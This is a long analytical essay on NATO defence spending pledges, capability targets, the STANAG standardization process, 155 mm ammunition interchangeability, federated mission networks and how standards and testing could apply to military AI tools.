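In 2014 the allies agreed on a much simpler goal, that all members should spend at least 2% of GDP on defence by 2024. Three members already did when they made the pledge, and about two-thirds did by 2024, according to NDIA, an American defence industry association. In June 2026, every European member had met the target for the first time, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium reaches NATO target for defence spending*. But a month later, PBS's *NATO chief demands allies present credible plans to reach defense spending targets* still described some countries as struggling with 2%. Members' own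 defence ministries report the spending figures to NATO under an agreed definition.

The rise alone does not show that the pledge worked. The allies made the pledge in the year Russia seized Crimea, so either or both could explain any increase that followed. The effect of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is easier to separate from the pledge's because the invasion came eight years later. NATO's October 2020 reviews help because they record two governments' spending plans as they stood six years after the pledge and 16 months before the invasion.

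| Share of GDP spent on defence | 2009 | 2019 (estimate) | 2022 (forecast made in 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.35% | 1.31% | 1.40% |
| Netherlands | 1.43% | 1.36% | 1.45% |

Both countries spent a smaller share of GDP in 2019 than ten years earlier, and neither planned to come near 2% by 2022. NATO expected Dutch spending to fall again after 2022. Part of the planned increase was also due to the pandemic, which NATO expected to shrink the Dutch economy by 8% in 2020, making the same budget a larger share of GDP.

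However, comparing 2009 with 2019 may hide a reversal in between. When the allies made the pledge, Denmark was carrying out a plan to cut its defence budget by about 12%, according to a review from May of that year (NATO, 2014). It added money in 2019, and its parties agreed that the pledge would be the starting point for the next defence agreement. The Dutch also decided in 2017 to spend an extra EUR 5 billion between 2018 and 2021. The pledge may therefore have helped to stop the decline.

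Defence spending plans changed much faster after the invasion. In 2022, Denmark announced an increase and planned to reach 2% of GDP by 2030 (Euronews, 2023). Dutch plans of June 2022 included support units, some of which had not been in any earlier plan (NATO, 2022). By 2024, NATO projected Dutch spending at 2.05% of GDP, 0.6 percentage points above the forecast for 2022. The invasion is the most likely reason for most of this difference, though the Dutch government may have changed some plans before February 2022.

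The pledge may still have influenced how far governments went. The parties to the Danish Ministry of Defence's *Danish Defence Agreement 2024-2033* promised to spend 2% of GDP on defence permanently and described this as meeting NATO's target. A government that suddenly wanted to spend more could aim for the pledged figure and defend it at home as a promise already made. Estimating this effect properly would require comparing members with similar non-members, while allowing for economic growth and distance from Russia.

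In 2025 the allies pledged to spend 5% of GDP, with 3.5% for core defence and 1.5% for related spending such as roads and ports. Spain endorsed the goal but said that it could meet NATO's military requirements for less. Spending was tied more closely to capability targets this time. NATO (2025) described the new targets as the basis for the investment plan, and the Dutch ministry calculated that meeting the Netherlands' targets would cost about 3.5% of GDP, or at least EUR 16 to 19 billion a year on top of a budget of 2% of GDP. Slightly more than half of the extra cost came from targets that the country had accepted in 2021 but not yet met.

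In early 2026, some European allies could already outline a concrete path to 3.5%, according to a government report to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). NATO officials have meanwhile tried to turn attention back to forces. Allison, editor of the UK Defence Journal, quoted a senior official in 2026 as saying that NATO was "not so much interested in money" as in a clear path to the capabilities it needs.

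### The targets of 2025 and what they say about AI

Vandier said in March 2025 that NATO would ask members to raise their capability targets by 30%, and that they were already 30% behind on the old ones. If the old targets added up to 100, the allies would have had about 70 and would now need 130, an increase of 86%. In an article that month, Lapsley and Vandier gave a much smaller figure, about one-third more frontline capability than the alliance had at the time. The figures may differ partly because the second covers only frontline capability, and the allies may be further behind on transport and medical units than on combat forces.

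Sources also disagree about deadlines. Vandier told reporters that countries had no time constraints for meeting the targets, whereas the Dutch minister wrote that NATO specifies the year from which it needs each capability. NATO's published reviews support the minister, since they record how many years late a member is. Vandier may have meant that nobody can enforce the dates. The standard time for meeting all the targets has been 19 years, although NATO now expects members to deliver a significant part much sooner.

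The targets are classified. The Dutch ministry sent its parliament the draft list of national priorities only as a confidential annex. It publicly named four areas of growth: ground-based air and missile defence, ground-based fire support, land combat units, and the logistics, medical and other units that support them. None of these is AI, data or uncrewed systems, although all four could use them.

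Vandier named drones, AI tools, satellite imagery and robotics as a priority, after more conventional needs such as long-range artillery. Lapsley and Vandier gave examples of what members were already proposing. Britain was developing Project ASGARD, a software-driven system that uses drones to find and strike targets, and Vandier's command was working with allies around the Baltic on a surveillance system that uses uncrewed vessels. They presented both as ways to meet targets, but neither example shows that NATO assigned any member a target for AI.

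Petras compared NATO's published planning documents with its concept for fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace at once, and found no explicit targets for data exploitation. But Petras used only open sources and could not see the targets themselves, so the finding applies only to how NATO describes its planning in public. The older targets are better documented. The Dutch overviews of 2020 and 2024 and the Danish one of 2020 do not mention AI, but they cover uncrewed aircraft, mainly as reconnaissance platforms that a member has or lacks.

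A new planning cycle began in 2026. The official whom Allison quoted expected intensive political talks in the autumn to set its parameters, based on revised force requirements. NATO does not appear to have published anything about how AI will feature in them. The measurable steps that NATO promised in its 2024 AI strategy would have to enter the planning process at this stage or in the requirements that follow. If the cycle keeps to four years, they would reach members as targets in about 2029.

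### Counting forces or describing what they can do

Petras's main objection is that the process measures what forces have rather than what they can achieve together. The published Dutch targets support this, as they include 52 fighters, five surface warships and eight minehunting vessels. Software that combines data from all of these would be hard to express as a quantity. It would also be hard to plan for, because NATO gives members years to meet a target, while Lapsley and Vandier put Russia's innovation cycles at as little as 12 weeks.

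The two officials accept part of this criticism. They acknowledge that NATO used to ask mainly for numbers of platforms or personnel, and say that it increasingly asks for an effect, such as the ability to suppress enemy air defences. A member might replace some of an armoured brigade's vehicles with drones, and NATO could accept the new mix if modelling and simulation confirmed that it would achieve the required effect. Vandier gave the example of a brigade made up of 20% drones. If the drones made the brigade twice as lethal, the member would reach its target faster than by adding soldiers.

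In its defence planning, NATO describes each capability by its purpose, what it must be able to do, and the characteristics and conditions that make this possible. Its reviews assess the quality of forces as well as their numbers. NATO judged that Denmark's new armoured personnel carriers would lack the required firepower, and that its medium brigade, which needed 24 months' notice, would probably be unusable in a high-end conflict.

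A target worded as an effect lets a member use AI and may show whether the AI helps. It may not show the harm the AI does, depending on what the modellers include. For example, a brigade could be twice as lethal in a simulation without farms and still use a tool that mistakes farm traffic for military vehicles.

Planners could deal with this as they did with Mode 5, by attaching a standard, with tests and certificates, to the target. A reconnaissance target could then require that any software for recognising vehicles has passed an agreed test. NATO has no such test to cite yet, since its certificate for responsible AI is still in preparation. Writing one would also need a different kind of agreement, because under consensus minus one a member cannot veto its own target but can block the standard that the target would rely on.

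## NATO standardization agreements and how far members carry them out

NATO set up its first standardization agency in 1951, two years after the alliance was founded. A standardization agreement (STANAG) is only a short cover document for a standard, which contains the dimensions, message formats or test methods. Before planners could attach an AI test to a capability target, the test would have to go through NATO's process for making standards.

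### From a proposal to a published standard

The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) divides the standardization process into seven phases. If an ally wants a common test for software that finds vehicles in drone footage, for example, it sends a proposal to the responsible NATO committee, which asks every ally whether it sees the need and would lend experts. A requirement can also come from a higher level, such as a summit or the defence planning process. Allies cannot reject such a requirement because they have already endorsed it there, but they still have to settle the details.

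The committee then gives a working group a written task and a deadline. It also sets the promulgation criteria, the conditions for publishing the STANAG, such as how many members must ratify it. Before writing a new standard, the group must look first for a standard from outside NATO that it could adopt, then for a NATO standard that it could modify, and then for a civilian standards body that would write one jointly with NATO.

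Once the committee accepts a final draft, the Standardization Office sends it to all members for ratification, and the committee sets the deadline for replies. If enough members ratify and none objects, the office asks for permission to publish. Members have ten working days to object, and silence counts as consent. After publication, members report through an online tool when they have implemented the standard.

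The committee must review each standard at least every five years but may leave it unchanged. *Katalog chinnih standartiv NATO* (2026), the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's catalogue of NATO standards in force, still lists a 1995 agreement on naval visits to ports. The committee can approve minor amendments itself, but a change that significantly affects how people use the standard requires a new edition and another round of ratification. For the vehicle-finding test, the committee could perhaps switch to newer footage as a minor amendment, but it would probably have to ask all the members to ratify a higher required detection rate.

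NATO does not set an overall time limit for producing a standard. Riedenstein, Echikson and Landrum (2025), in a paper on military data for CEPA, a US policy institute, say it usually takes around two years, but their estimate comes from one interviewee, a former American officer. For urgent needs, a committee can use a fast track. This has the same phases with shorter deadlines and requires a first review within two years. Any ally can still stop a fast-track standard by objecting.

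### Six ways to answer

A member can give one of six answers to a request for ratification.

| Answer | What the member tells NATO | Counts towards publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | It agrees in full and gives a schedule or date | Yes |
| Ratifying and implementing, with reservations | It gives a schedule or date but will leave out part of the standard | Yes |
| Ratifying, future implementation | It agrees in full and intends to implement, but cannot say when | Yes |
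| Ratifying, future implementation, with reservations | It will leave out part of the standard and cannot say when it will do the rest | Yes |
| Not ratifying | It disagrees, or is unable to implement the standard | No |
| Not participating | It lacks the capability concerned or the staff to study the document, or does not wish to take part | No |

The last two answers are abstentions. A member that wants to stop the standard has to object explicitly.

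A reservation is a member's formal statement of which parts of a standard it will not implement, or will not implement in full. The rules do not limit what a member may reserve, and members are only asked to explain a reservation and to check from time to time whether it still applies.

Myriounis described how Greece decides its response to a NATO standard. Its experts first ask whether the standard concerns a capability Greece has. If it doesn't, Greece answers "not participating". Otherwise, they check whether there is a real need for interoperability and work out what the change would mean for doctrine, training, budgets and law. The budget can be the hard part. One of the backup slides put the cost of interoperability at up to 40% of spending on buying and maintaining equipment, but gave no source.

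A member can ratify a STANAG without changing anything. If NATO turned the vehicle-finding test into a STANAG, an ally that already uses such a tool but has never measured its false alarms could answer "ratifying, future implementation". NATO's database would record it as having ratified, and its answer would count as much as that of an ally with a finished test range. But it would not have to run any tests, because it had not named a date. It would be supposed to update its answer once it had a schedule, but no rule sets a deadline for having one. If the committee had asked for 14 ratifications, 14 such answers would be enough to publish the standard, even if no army had set a date for using it.

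A member could also promise to apply the test from 2028 but enter a reservation that lets it skip the footage of refugee columns, which is the part of the test that protects civilians.

Members are supposed to implement standards in line with their answers and their capability targets. If they don't, the committee can "encourage" them. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* describes the system as basically voluntary, with priority for STANAGs needed to meet a capability target.

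### What members report back

NATO figures shown at a 2020 US standardization conference give an idea of how many members confirm that they have carried out a standard. The figures covered eleven joint publications, mostly doctrine, which tells forces how to do a task together. Each publication had received between 5 and 14 national implementation reports, with an average of 9.5, in an alliance of about 30 members. The publication on imagery intelligence, the kind of work the vehicle-finding tool would do, had 7.

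For each of the eleven, fewer than half of the allies had confirmed in writing that they had implemented it. These numbers do not show how many used them. An army may train by a NATO manual for years without anyone reporting it, since members face no penalty for failing to report. Some members also have no use for a given publication. The one with 5 reports was about oceanographic support, which a landlocked country hardly needs. The numbers can also overstate use, because members assess their own implementation and may report a standard that their units ignore.

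Time seems to explain part of the gap, perhaps because reports come in slowly. The three oldest publications, from 2008 to 2015, averaged 12.7 reports, the five from 2016 averaged 9.2, and the three from 2017 and 2018 averaged 7. But the oldest publication still had only 14 after about 12 years. The sample is also small, and NATO may have picked weak cases, since it used the sample to persuade members' military representatives to help in "reviving interoperability".

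In charts of individual STANAGs, NATO staff put "future implementation" without a date in the same group as no response. They therefore did not treat such an answer as much of a commitment, even though it counts towards publication. The staff also reported that, at each of the six military boards that oversee standards, between 4 and 11 allies missed more than half of the meetings in 2018.

In October 2023 Siebold reported for Reuters, citing NATO's Admiral Bauer, that 14 allies had reserved the right to deviate from NATO's standard for 155 mm artillery ammunition.

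### Why 155 mm shells are not interchangeable

Many NATO howitzers fire shells 155 mm across. A complete round consists of the projectile, the fuze that sets it off, the propelling charge and the primer that ignites the charge. Two rounds are interchangeable if a gun crew can swap one for the other safely and hit the target with similar effect.

NATO has managed to put a common standard into practice for rifle ammunition, as described in European Security & Defence's *The NATO Ammunition Interchangeability Challenge in the Land Domain* (2026), by Osman Tasman, a former secretary of NATO's army armaments group. NATO's two regional test centres, in Britain and the United States, or approved national laboratories test each design using the same manual. A design that passes gets a NATO number and the right to carry an interchangeability symbol. The maker must then submit a production sample every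 year. NATO's procurement agency adds a reason to comply, because its ammunition partnership buys standard small-arms rounds only if they have passed. Most of the remaining problems come from countries that occasionally skip the process.

NATO has no such central test for artillery. Testing large shells is expensive, open-air results are hard to reproduce, and the allies have not found an easy way to choose a single reference gun. Each country therefore certifies the combinations of gun, projectile, fuze, charge and primer that it buys, and reports the results to NATO under STANAG 4425. NATO compiles the reports in a publication called AOP-29, which is not a certificate. Countries often repeat one another's tests because their laws require national certification and they do not recognise each other's results. By the time of the war in Ukraine, AOP-29 held nothing on systems fielded after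 the mid-1990s. Experts expected to release a digital replacement by the end of 2025.

Testing every combination of gun and ammunition is not feasible. NATO staff counted more than 60,000 theoretical combinations across just five of the main artillery-producing countries. Many make no sense, such as a long-range shell in an old short-range gun, but nobody can rule out the rest without a test.

Bauer blamed business interests, comparing artillery makers to printer makers, who earn their money on the ink. If a shell fits only the same firm's gun, armies have to keep buying from that firm. Bauer said that the 14 reservations meant 14 different types of 155 mm ammunition. Tasman's account suggests that dropping the reservations would solve only part of the problem, because the untested combinations, the outdated data and the guarantee contracts that allow only certain brands would remain. But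 Tasman also lists protection of industry, because firms hold the technical data and do not want competitors to see it.

### What the war in Ukraine revealed

Normally, an army fires its own shells from its own guns and borrows from an ally only in an emergency. Ukraine received guns and shells from many countries at once and had to mix them every day. Soon after the first deliveries, Ukrainian gunners were sending photographs of components to NATO and national headquarters to ask whether they could fire a particular shell with a particular charge. Experts could answer only if some country had tested the combination or if they could make a reasonable estimate.

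In the Modern War Institute's *Guns and Ammo*, Major Eric Johnson, an American artillery officer who advised the support mission for Ukraine in 2024 and 2025, reports that Ukrainian forces used 17 types of 155 mm howitzer and nearly 50 models of high-explosive shell. Some combinations were dangerous. For example, the M107 shell, which the United States first approved in 1958, can withstand at most four increments of a modern American charge that comes in packs of five. Each component met its standard, but a crew that loaded the whole pack would overstress the shell. Unsafe combinations damaged guns and killed crew members.

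Other mixtures were safe but inaccurate. To hit a target with the first round, a crew needs a firing table, which gives the settings for a particular gun and ammunition. Without one, the crew has to correct its aim shot by shot, which wastes shells and gives the enemy time to move. Ukraine partly solved this with its Kropyva software, which builds a usable table from two or three test shots, though only for conditions like those of the test.

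The failure most like an AI problem involved a device that programs fuzes electronically. Ukrainian crews could not set another ally's fuzes with their American device because the device's software did not list that fuze type, and the manufacturer would have had to send an update. Both products complied with the relevant STANAG, which covered the signals, but nobody had checked whether they worked together.

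A NATO official said in 2024 that standardization had been "good on paper, but not so good on the battlefield", according to Militarnyi's *NATO summit to agree on standardization of 155-mm shells* (2024), which relays a Reuters report.

AI differs from ammunition, but allies would probably also have to test many combinations of equipment and conditions. If they used ten vehicle-finding tools with 20 types of camera in four seasons, they would have 800 combinations to test, and some would need retesting each time a tool was retrained. Testers can run software on recorded footage as often as they like, while each artillery test uses up shells and wears the barrel. Allies could therefore test far more combinations for AI than for ammunition if they shared their footage, but they are reluctant to do so.

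### Proposals for stronger checks

Riedenstein, Echikson and Landrum make the most forceful proposals. Landrum is a retired American general who was deputy chair of NATO's Military Committee until 2023. In their paper for CEPA, they argue that NATO's two strategic commands could use exercises to test whether members meet material and digital standards. NATO could also penalize members that ignore a standard by excluding them from exercises, joint training or collective purchases. They also argue that suppliers of digital technology should have to make their products "secure and interoperable by design". The paper draws on workshops and interviews. Microsoft supported its publication, which is a reason for caution about its enthusiasm for cloud services, but less so about its ideas on enforcement.

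Checks during exercises look the most practical of the three. In 2020, NATO staff recommended something similar, making the use of STANAGs central to exercises and part of members' readiness reports. NATO already relies on standards when it evaluates whether a unit can carry out its mission. An exercise would also provide better evidence than a form, because it would show whether a headquarters can open an ally's video. It could also test the vehicle-finding tool. The organisers know where every tank and truck is, so they could count what the software missed and what it wrongly flagged, though the result would hold only for that place and season.

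Exclusion is harder to imagine, since the members most likely to be excluded could block it. Keeping a member out of exercises would also give allies fewer chances to discover that their equipment does not work together. Shutting it out of collective purchases seems less self-defeating. The rule on rifle ammunition is a mild version of this, since it excludes products instead of countries.

Contracts can make a standard binding. A defence ministry that writes a STANAG into a purchase contract can refuse products that do not meet it. At present, contracts often hinder standardization, since guarantee and maintenance terms may tie a gun to particular brands of ammunition. Tasman, in European Security & Defence, calls for contracts that allow interchangeable rounds, mutual recognition of national certificates, and exercises in which units swap ammunition. NATO can write such terms into its own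 contracts, but each member would have to change its contracts separately.

Some allies are trying to reduce the number of combinations instead. In July 2026 NATO announced a project to set the parameters for a future 155 mm round that any ally could use. The Brussels Times' *NATO allies ramp up strike systems in response to growing defence demands* (2026) lists nine participants: Canada, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Norway, Slovakia, Sweden and Turkey. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy are not among them, although they signed an agreement in 2009 to make their 155 mm guns and ammunition as interchangeable as possible. Unless some of them join, the project will have trouble changing what most NATO guns fire. The European Union is also paying EUR 50 million for a programme to harmonise national ammunition tests, according to Defence Industry Europe's *European Defence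 Agency to coordinate €50 million programme*.

The main objection to compulsory standards is that they can lock in a technology before it has matured. For example, NATO cancelled its standards for 105 mm and 120 mm tank ammunition more than a decade ago because they were obsolete and some countries saw them as obstacles to innovation. After the invasion of Ukraine, experts began studying how to update them. The case supports both sides of the argument, since the old standards no longer fit the technology, but the allies missed them once they needed to share ammunition.

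The objection is stronger for AI, which changes faster than tank guns. Even the CEPA paper accepts that an agreed standard would probably be out of date by the time members implemented it. NATO seems to share this worry in its work on counter-drone systems. UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* reports that the alliance is developing a quality mark to show buyers which systems have been properly tested. NATO chose a mark because formal certification would be too slow and burdensome.

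How much a standard slows development depends on what it specifies. A rule that required a particular kind of neural network would soon be a burden, while a rule on how to count false alarms would leave developers free to change their software every week. Even then, the test footage would go out of date as vehicles and camouflage changed. Minimum scores fall in between. They could shut out a promising tool that is still immature, but without them a member could field a tool that had done badly on the test.

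### Standards for military AI in 2026

Several STANAGs affect AI tools without being about AI. Besides the video format in STANAG 4609, there are agreed formats for still images, moving targets detected by radar and the tracks of objects that sensors follow. An AI tool can take its input and send its results in these formats. These are coordination standards and do not set how often the software may be wrong. Drone airworthiness standards mainly cover whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

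NATO does not appear to have published a STANAG that sets performance or testing requirements for AI. Drafts may exist out of public view, since NATO classifies part of its standards work. The review board's planned certificate for responsible AI is the best-known effort toward such requirements.

SAPIENT, which began in Britain's defence ministry, is the closest NATO has to an AI standard. It is an open standard for connecting sensors that use AI to spot drones and other threats to the software that combines their reports and assigns a response. In a September report for Janes, Savage (2023) wrote that SAPIENT had linked companies' sensors to 12 command-and-control applications at a NATO trial in the Netherlands. At the time, NATO planned to make it a STANAG, with a year of ratification starting in 2024 and approval from 14 countries.

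NATO has since chosen a weaker instrument. According to the British government's *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, SAPIENT will be the basis of a standardization recommendation, or STANREC, which members use voluntarily and do not ratify. The choice is odd because NATO's rules reserve STANRECs for matters unrelated to interoperability, and SAPIENT exists to make different firms' equipment work together. The reason for the change is unclear, but a STANREC may have been quicker to approve because it only requires that no one object.

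Sources also differ on whether NATO has finished adopting SAPIENT. The British page describes adoption as still under way, whereas Defence Online (2026) treats it as complete and says it is creating a "de facto requirement" for allied purchases. That article is promotional, and its claim about purchases would need evidence from contracts. However, Britain has adopted SAPIENT as its standard for counter-drone technology, and if other large buyers do the same, suppliers may have to follow it whatever its legal status.

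SAPIENT defines the information that components exchange and leaves their inner workings to the manufacturer. This addresses the worry about immature technology, since a firm can replace its detection software without changing the standard. However, compliance does not show that a component detects accurately. Britain's defence laboratory has released free software that lets anyone check whether a component's messages follow the standard, but a sensor that reported a seagull as an attack drone would pass if its message were correctly formatted.

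## Standards as a condition for joining NATO mission networks

NATO cannot penalise a member that ratifies a STANAG and never uses it. It has more leverage over members that want to join a mission network, a shared computer network for an operation, because an army that doesn't follow the technical rules cannot connect and has to fight without the shared map of allied positions. NATO's first large network of this kind grew out of the war in Afghanistan.

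### One network for 48 countries

The international force in Afghanistan grew from about 5,000 troops in and around Kabul to well over 100,000 from 48 countries by 2010, seven years after NATO took command. RAND, an American research institute, reported to the US Army in 2014 that regional headquarters and their partners had relied mainly on four separate networks, including the secret American one and NATO's own. Governments were used to sharing information only with people who needed to know it, and their systems were hard to connect anyway.

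Engineers tried to join the networks with guards, which are filters that let through only approved data. A guard works well when every message has the same layout, because it can check each field. It handles Word and PDF files badly, and those were the files people most wanted to share. In 2008, participants in an American military conference in Qatar concluded that guards would ruin this kind of sharing without reducing the risk much. They proposed moving everyone in the Afghan mission onto one network at one level of secrecy, so files would no longer have to cross a boundary.

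The force's commander, General David McKiernan, approved the idea in 2009. General Stanley McChrystal, who took over that year, required every partner nation to share its data on the new network. The Afghan Mission Network opened in 2010, and 48 nations were using it in 2011. Each country kept its own system, such as Britain's Overtask or Italy's CAESAR, and connected it to a common core. The network first carried chat, email, telephone and video calls, and later added incident reports and the positions of friendly troops. An American-run test programme eventually reviewed every upgrade before it was installed.

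This is fairly good evidence that a condition of access can change what members do. Voluntary efforts from 2005 had produced little more than an email exchange and a British connection, whereas most of the coalition joined within about two years of McChrystal's order. But McChrystal was commanding a war, the United States supplied most of the troops, and the partners wanted the information. RAND concluded from documents, visits and interviews, not measurements, that the network gave partners a better picture of events. To get this benefit, governments had to relax security rules so that more people could see more data.

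### Agreeing the rules before the next operation

The coalition needed nine years to get a common network. Under Federated Mission Networking (FMN), NATO and its partners try to agree the rules before an operation starts. NATO defines a federation as an association whose members keep control of their own capabilities but comply with requirements they negotiated in advance. Countries and organisations that do the continuing work, including some outside NATO, are called affiliates. They take part in tests and exercises, and may join a mission network once they reach the required level of compliance.

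NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023), the command that prepares future forces, reports that the Military Committee of senior allied officers sets the direction and the affiliates maintain the specifications in working groups. Technical experts help turn ideas into specifications and measurable criteria at a workshop called TIDE Sprint (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026). The affiliates issue the results in numbered packages called spirals.

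NATO's *User Applications* lists standards for Spiral 5, in entries whose code suggests a date of December 2022. Some of the standards are STANAGs, and many others come from the civilian bodies that write internet standards. According to NATO, the allies committed in 2023 to equip the forces they provide to the alliance with FMN-compliant command systems and to report progress every year. NATO does not appear to publish those reports.

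NATO has trouble keeping up with its own specifications. In its October 2025 market survey, *DCIS FMN Spiral-4 and Spiral 5 Compliancy*, NCIA, the agency that runs NATO's networks, asked industry how to bring the alliance's deployable communications up to Spiral 5. It said non-compliance reduces NATO's ability to command forces. NATO owns these systems and can upgrade them without asking 32 defence ministries to change their budgets, so some members are probably behind too, though others may be ahead.

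### Three weeks of testing in Poland

Members test whether their systems work together at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX), which NATO holds every year in Bydgoszcz, Poland. In the table below, the first column uses figures from NATO Allied Command Transformation (2025), and the second uses figures from NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026) and NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026).

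| | CWIX 2025 | CWIX 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 3,000 | More than 4,000 |
| Countries | 40, including some organisations | 46 |
| Systems and other capabilities tested | More than 570 | More than 600 |
| Tests | More than 25,000 | More than 30,000 |

These figures are rough. A day before the same exercise ended, Polskie Radio's *NATO's largest interoperability exercise wraps up in Poland with 40,000 system tests* (2026) reported more than 40,000 tests of more than 500 systems.

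In June 2026, engineers and operators spent three weeks connecting hundreds of national and NATO systems. One ally's report of an aircraft may have to pass through several national systems before it appears on the shared map, and the teams check whether it arrives intact. When a connection fails, they repair it and try again. Based on NATO's figures, they ran an average of about 50 tests for each capability.

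NATO does not appear to publish how many tests fail. Allied Command Transformation reported only that some systems worked as intended and others showed problems once dozens of countries' systems were connected. NRDC-GR (2026), a NATO corps headquarters in Greece, reported that it successfully completed 595 of its 677 assigned tests (88%) with a Spiral 5 configuration. The other 82 may have failed or never been run. This result is probably better than most, since the headquarters chose to publish it.

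Even so, the scale far exceeds what NATO has managed for artillery ammunition, partly because engineers can repeat a failed connection test the same day.

The 2025 exercise also included several AI systems and an area for start-ups, according to NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise* (2025). The published results cover connections but not how often any AI system was right.

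### Advisory until a member joins

In January 2026, NATO's Alliance Digital Strategy explicitly made its principles and objectives, which are otherwise only advice to members, mandatory for every nation that joins a federated network set up for a NATO-led operation or for high-level political and military consultation. NATO did this so that forces can work together from the start, which they could not do in Afghanistan.

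Many of the principles, such as the one that leaders should promote "digital-first mindsets", are too general to check when a member connects. Under the most concrete one, national systems must follow the FMN specifications on the agreed timetable if they serve forces assigned to NATO's top commander in Europe or forces meant to contribute to NATO's defence plans. This could affect a large part of some armies. NATO worded it as an obligation but placed it among the principles that are only advisory until a member joins a network. A government that doesn't want to pay for an upgrade in peacetime could therefore delay the upgrade.

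The strategy is much less demanding about the responsible use of AI. NATO wants to promote the wide use of AI in its digital services "with consideration for" its six principles. Even when this becomes mandatory, a member would only have to consider the principles, and no test would show whether it had.

NATO also mentions a compliance mechanism but does not explain who could refuse a connection. Refusing a small contingent with an outdated radio system is easy, but it would be much harder to refuse a large ally that brought an army corps in a crisis, since a commander would probably rather have a badly connected corps than none. A member could also upgrade the few headquarters it assigns to NATO and leave the rest of its army unchanged.

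Planning could make it easier for members to meet the standards for joining. NATO expects its political guidance for 2027 and the resulting capability targets to drive its digital work, so a member could receive a target for compliant systems years before it needs them. The target would give its defence ministry a reason to budget for the upgrade, which the member would have to finish before it could join the network.

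### What an AI service needs in order to connect

If the member that bought the vehicle-finding tool wanted to send video and the tool's flags live to a multinational corps headquarters, it would first have to put both into formats that the headquarters can read, such as STANAG 4609 for the video.

Each item would then need a security label. STANAG 4774 specifies a machine-readable format for the label, and STANAG 4778 specifies how to attach it to the data. NATO requires such labels in its data architecture to control access. The label on a flag might mark it as secret and list seven countries allowed to see it.

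The headquarters' staff also have to prove who they are. The Spiral 5 list includes civilian standards that let one organisation's server confirm a user's identity to another's. A Polish officer could log in with a Polish account, and the tool's owner could accept Poland's confirmation of the officer's identity, compare it with the label, and show or withhold the flag. The owner keeps control of its data without having to create accounts for every ally.

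Finally, a security authority has to accredit the tool, which means accepting the risk of running it on a classified network. NATO's Security Accreditation Board did this for Maven, the AI command system NATO bought, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*.

Accreditation may limit where the software runs. NATO allows commercial cloud services to handle information marked Restricted but not Secret, according to a December 2026 talk by Dylan Brown of NCIA, reported in Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování*. Brown estimated that about 80% of administrative and operational work is at the Restricted level. The Afghan network was secret, however. If a future mission network is too, a tool that runs only in its manufacturer's cloud could not process NATO's secret data, and the owner would have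 to install it, and every retrained version, on military computers.

As with the video format, none of these requirements concerns whether the tool can find a vehicle.

Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, said in May 2026 that allies share even commercially produced intelligence through exceptions and workarounds, according to Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026). With AI, he added, they also have to ask whose model produced the result, what data it was trained on, and what confidence threshold was used. Lynch wanted national and commercial partners to use one common AI model and interface. That would make results easier to compare, but every ally would share the model's errors, such as missed vehicles, and 32 governments would have to agree on the model.

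### What Link 16 leaves out

Link 16, a secure data link that aircraft, ships and missile batteries use, is a connection standard that works. *NATO's digital arsenal* (2026), a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, explains that Link 16 carries tracks and other information, such as the positions of friendly forces. To make a track, a ship or battery works out which of its radar's echoes, called plots, belong to a real object, such as an aircraft on a certain course, and combines them. A frigate's crew can therefore see what a Patriot battery has found without knowing how the battery's radar works. Link 16 is a coordination standard, and the members only had to agree on a small set of messages.

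The designers kept the messages small because raw radar data would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s. As a result, a battery discards any echo it cannot identify with confidence, even though another radar might have detected something in the same place.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the spots a radar checks contains an aircraft, and that a spot with an aircraft is 30 times as likely to return a certain faint echo as a spot without one. A radar that receives this echo should put the chance of an aircraft at about 23%, too low to report. If a second radar independently receives the same echo from the same spot, the chance rises to about 90%. But neither radar sends its echo over Link 16, so nobody combines the two.

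The vehicle-finding tool would lose information in the same way if its owner shared only flags, because an ally would see the objects that passed the owner's confidence threshold but not those that fell just below it. Sharing the footage would solve this, but states are reluctant to share raw data. Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, combines drone footage, radar returns and intercepts, but it serves only one country's armed forces.

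Standards also give power to whoever maintains them. ECFR's example is the Government Reference Architecture, American software for operating and integrating drones. The US Air Force manages its updates, and two European drone makers told ECFR that they cannot see substantial parts of the code. American export rules could also restrict the sale of European drones built around it. ECFR proposes giving such software to an independent multinational authority, or building a European alternative if Washington refuses. The evidence about the code comes from only two manufacturers, both of which would gain from a European alternative. FMN is closer to what ECFR proposes, since its affiliates write the specifications together.

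### AI as a translator

Some NATO officials now hope that AI can connect systems that do not share a standard. In October 2026, NATO brought industry and military teams from more than 30 countries to Latvia for Federated Unified Sensing and Effects (FUSE), a set of trials covering networks, defence against drones, and targeting. Shephard Media's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* reports that NATO tried to show that AI could connect different command systems as an alternative to a STANAG. Shephard Media's *NATO experiments with solutions to integrate networks, AI and uncrewed systems* reports that NATO had held the network trials separately a year earlier, to refine requirements and move towards standardised equipment.

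Admiral Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, went further on 25 November. Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament* quoted him as saying "For NATO, this is extraordinary news", because the alliance could now achieve interoperability through AI. An AFP report in Boursorama, *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre*, more cautiously noted that AI does not make standards wholly obsolete.

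NATO has not published how many systems AI connected at FUSE or how many mistakes it made. IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* reports that NATO described the event as an experiment, not a purchase. One part of the work aims to cut the time between information and decision by more than 50%. According to The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats*, NATO still had to assess the findings. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, chair of the Military Committee, expected units on the eastern flank to have a working multinational sensor-to-weapon chain against drone swarms in 2027.

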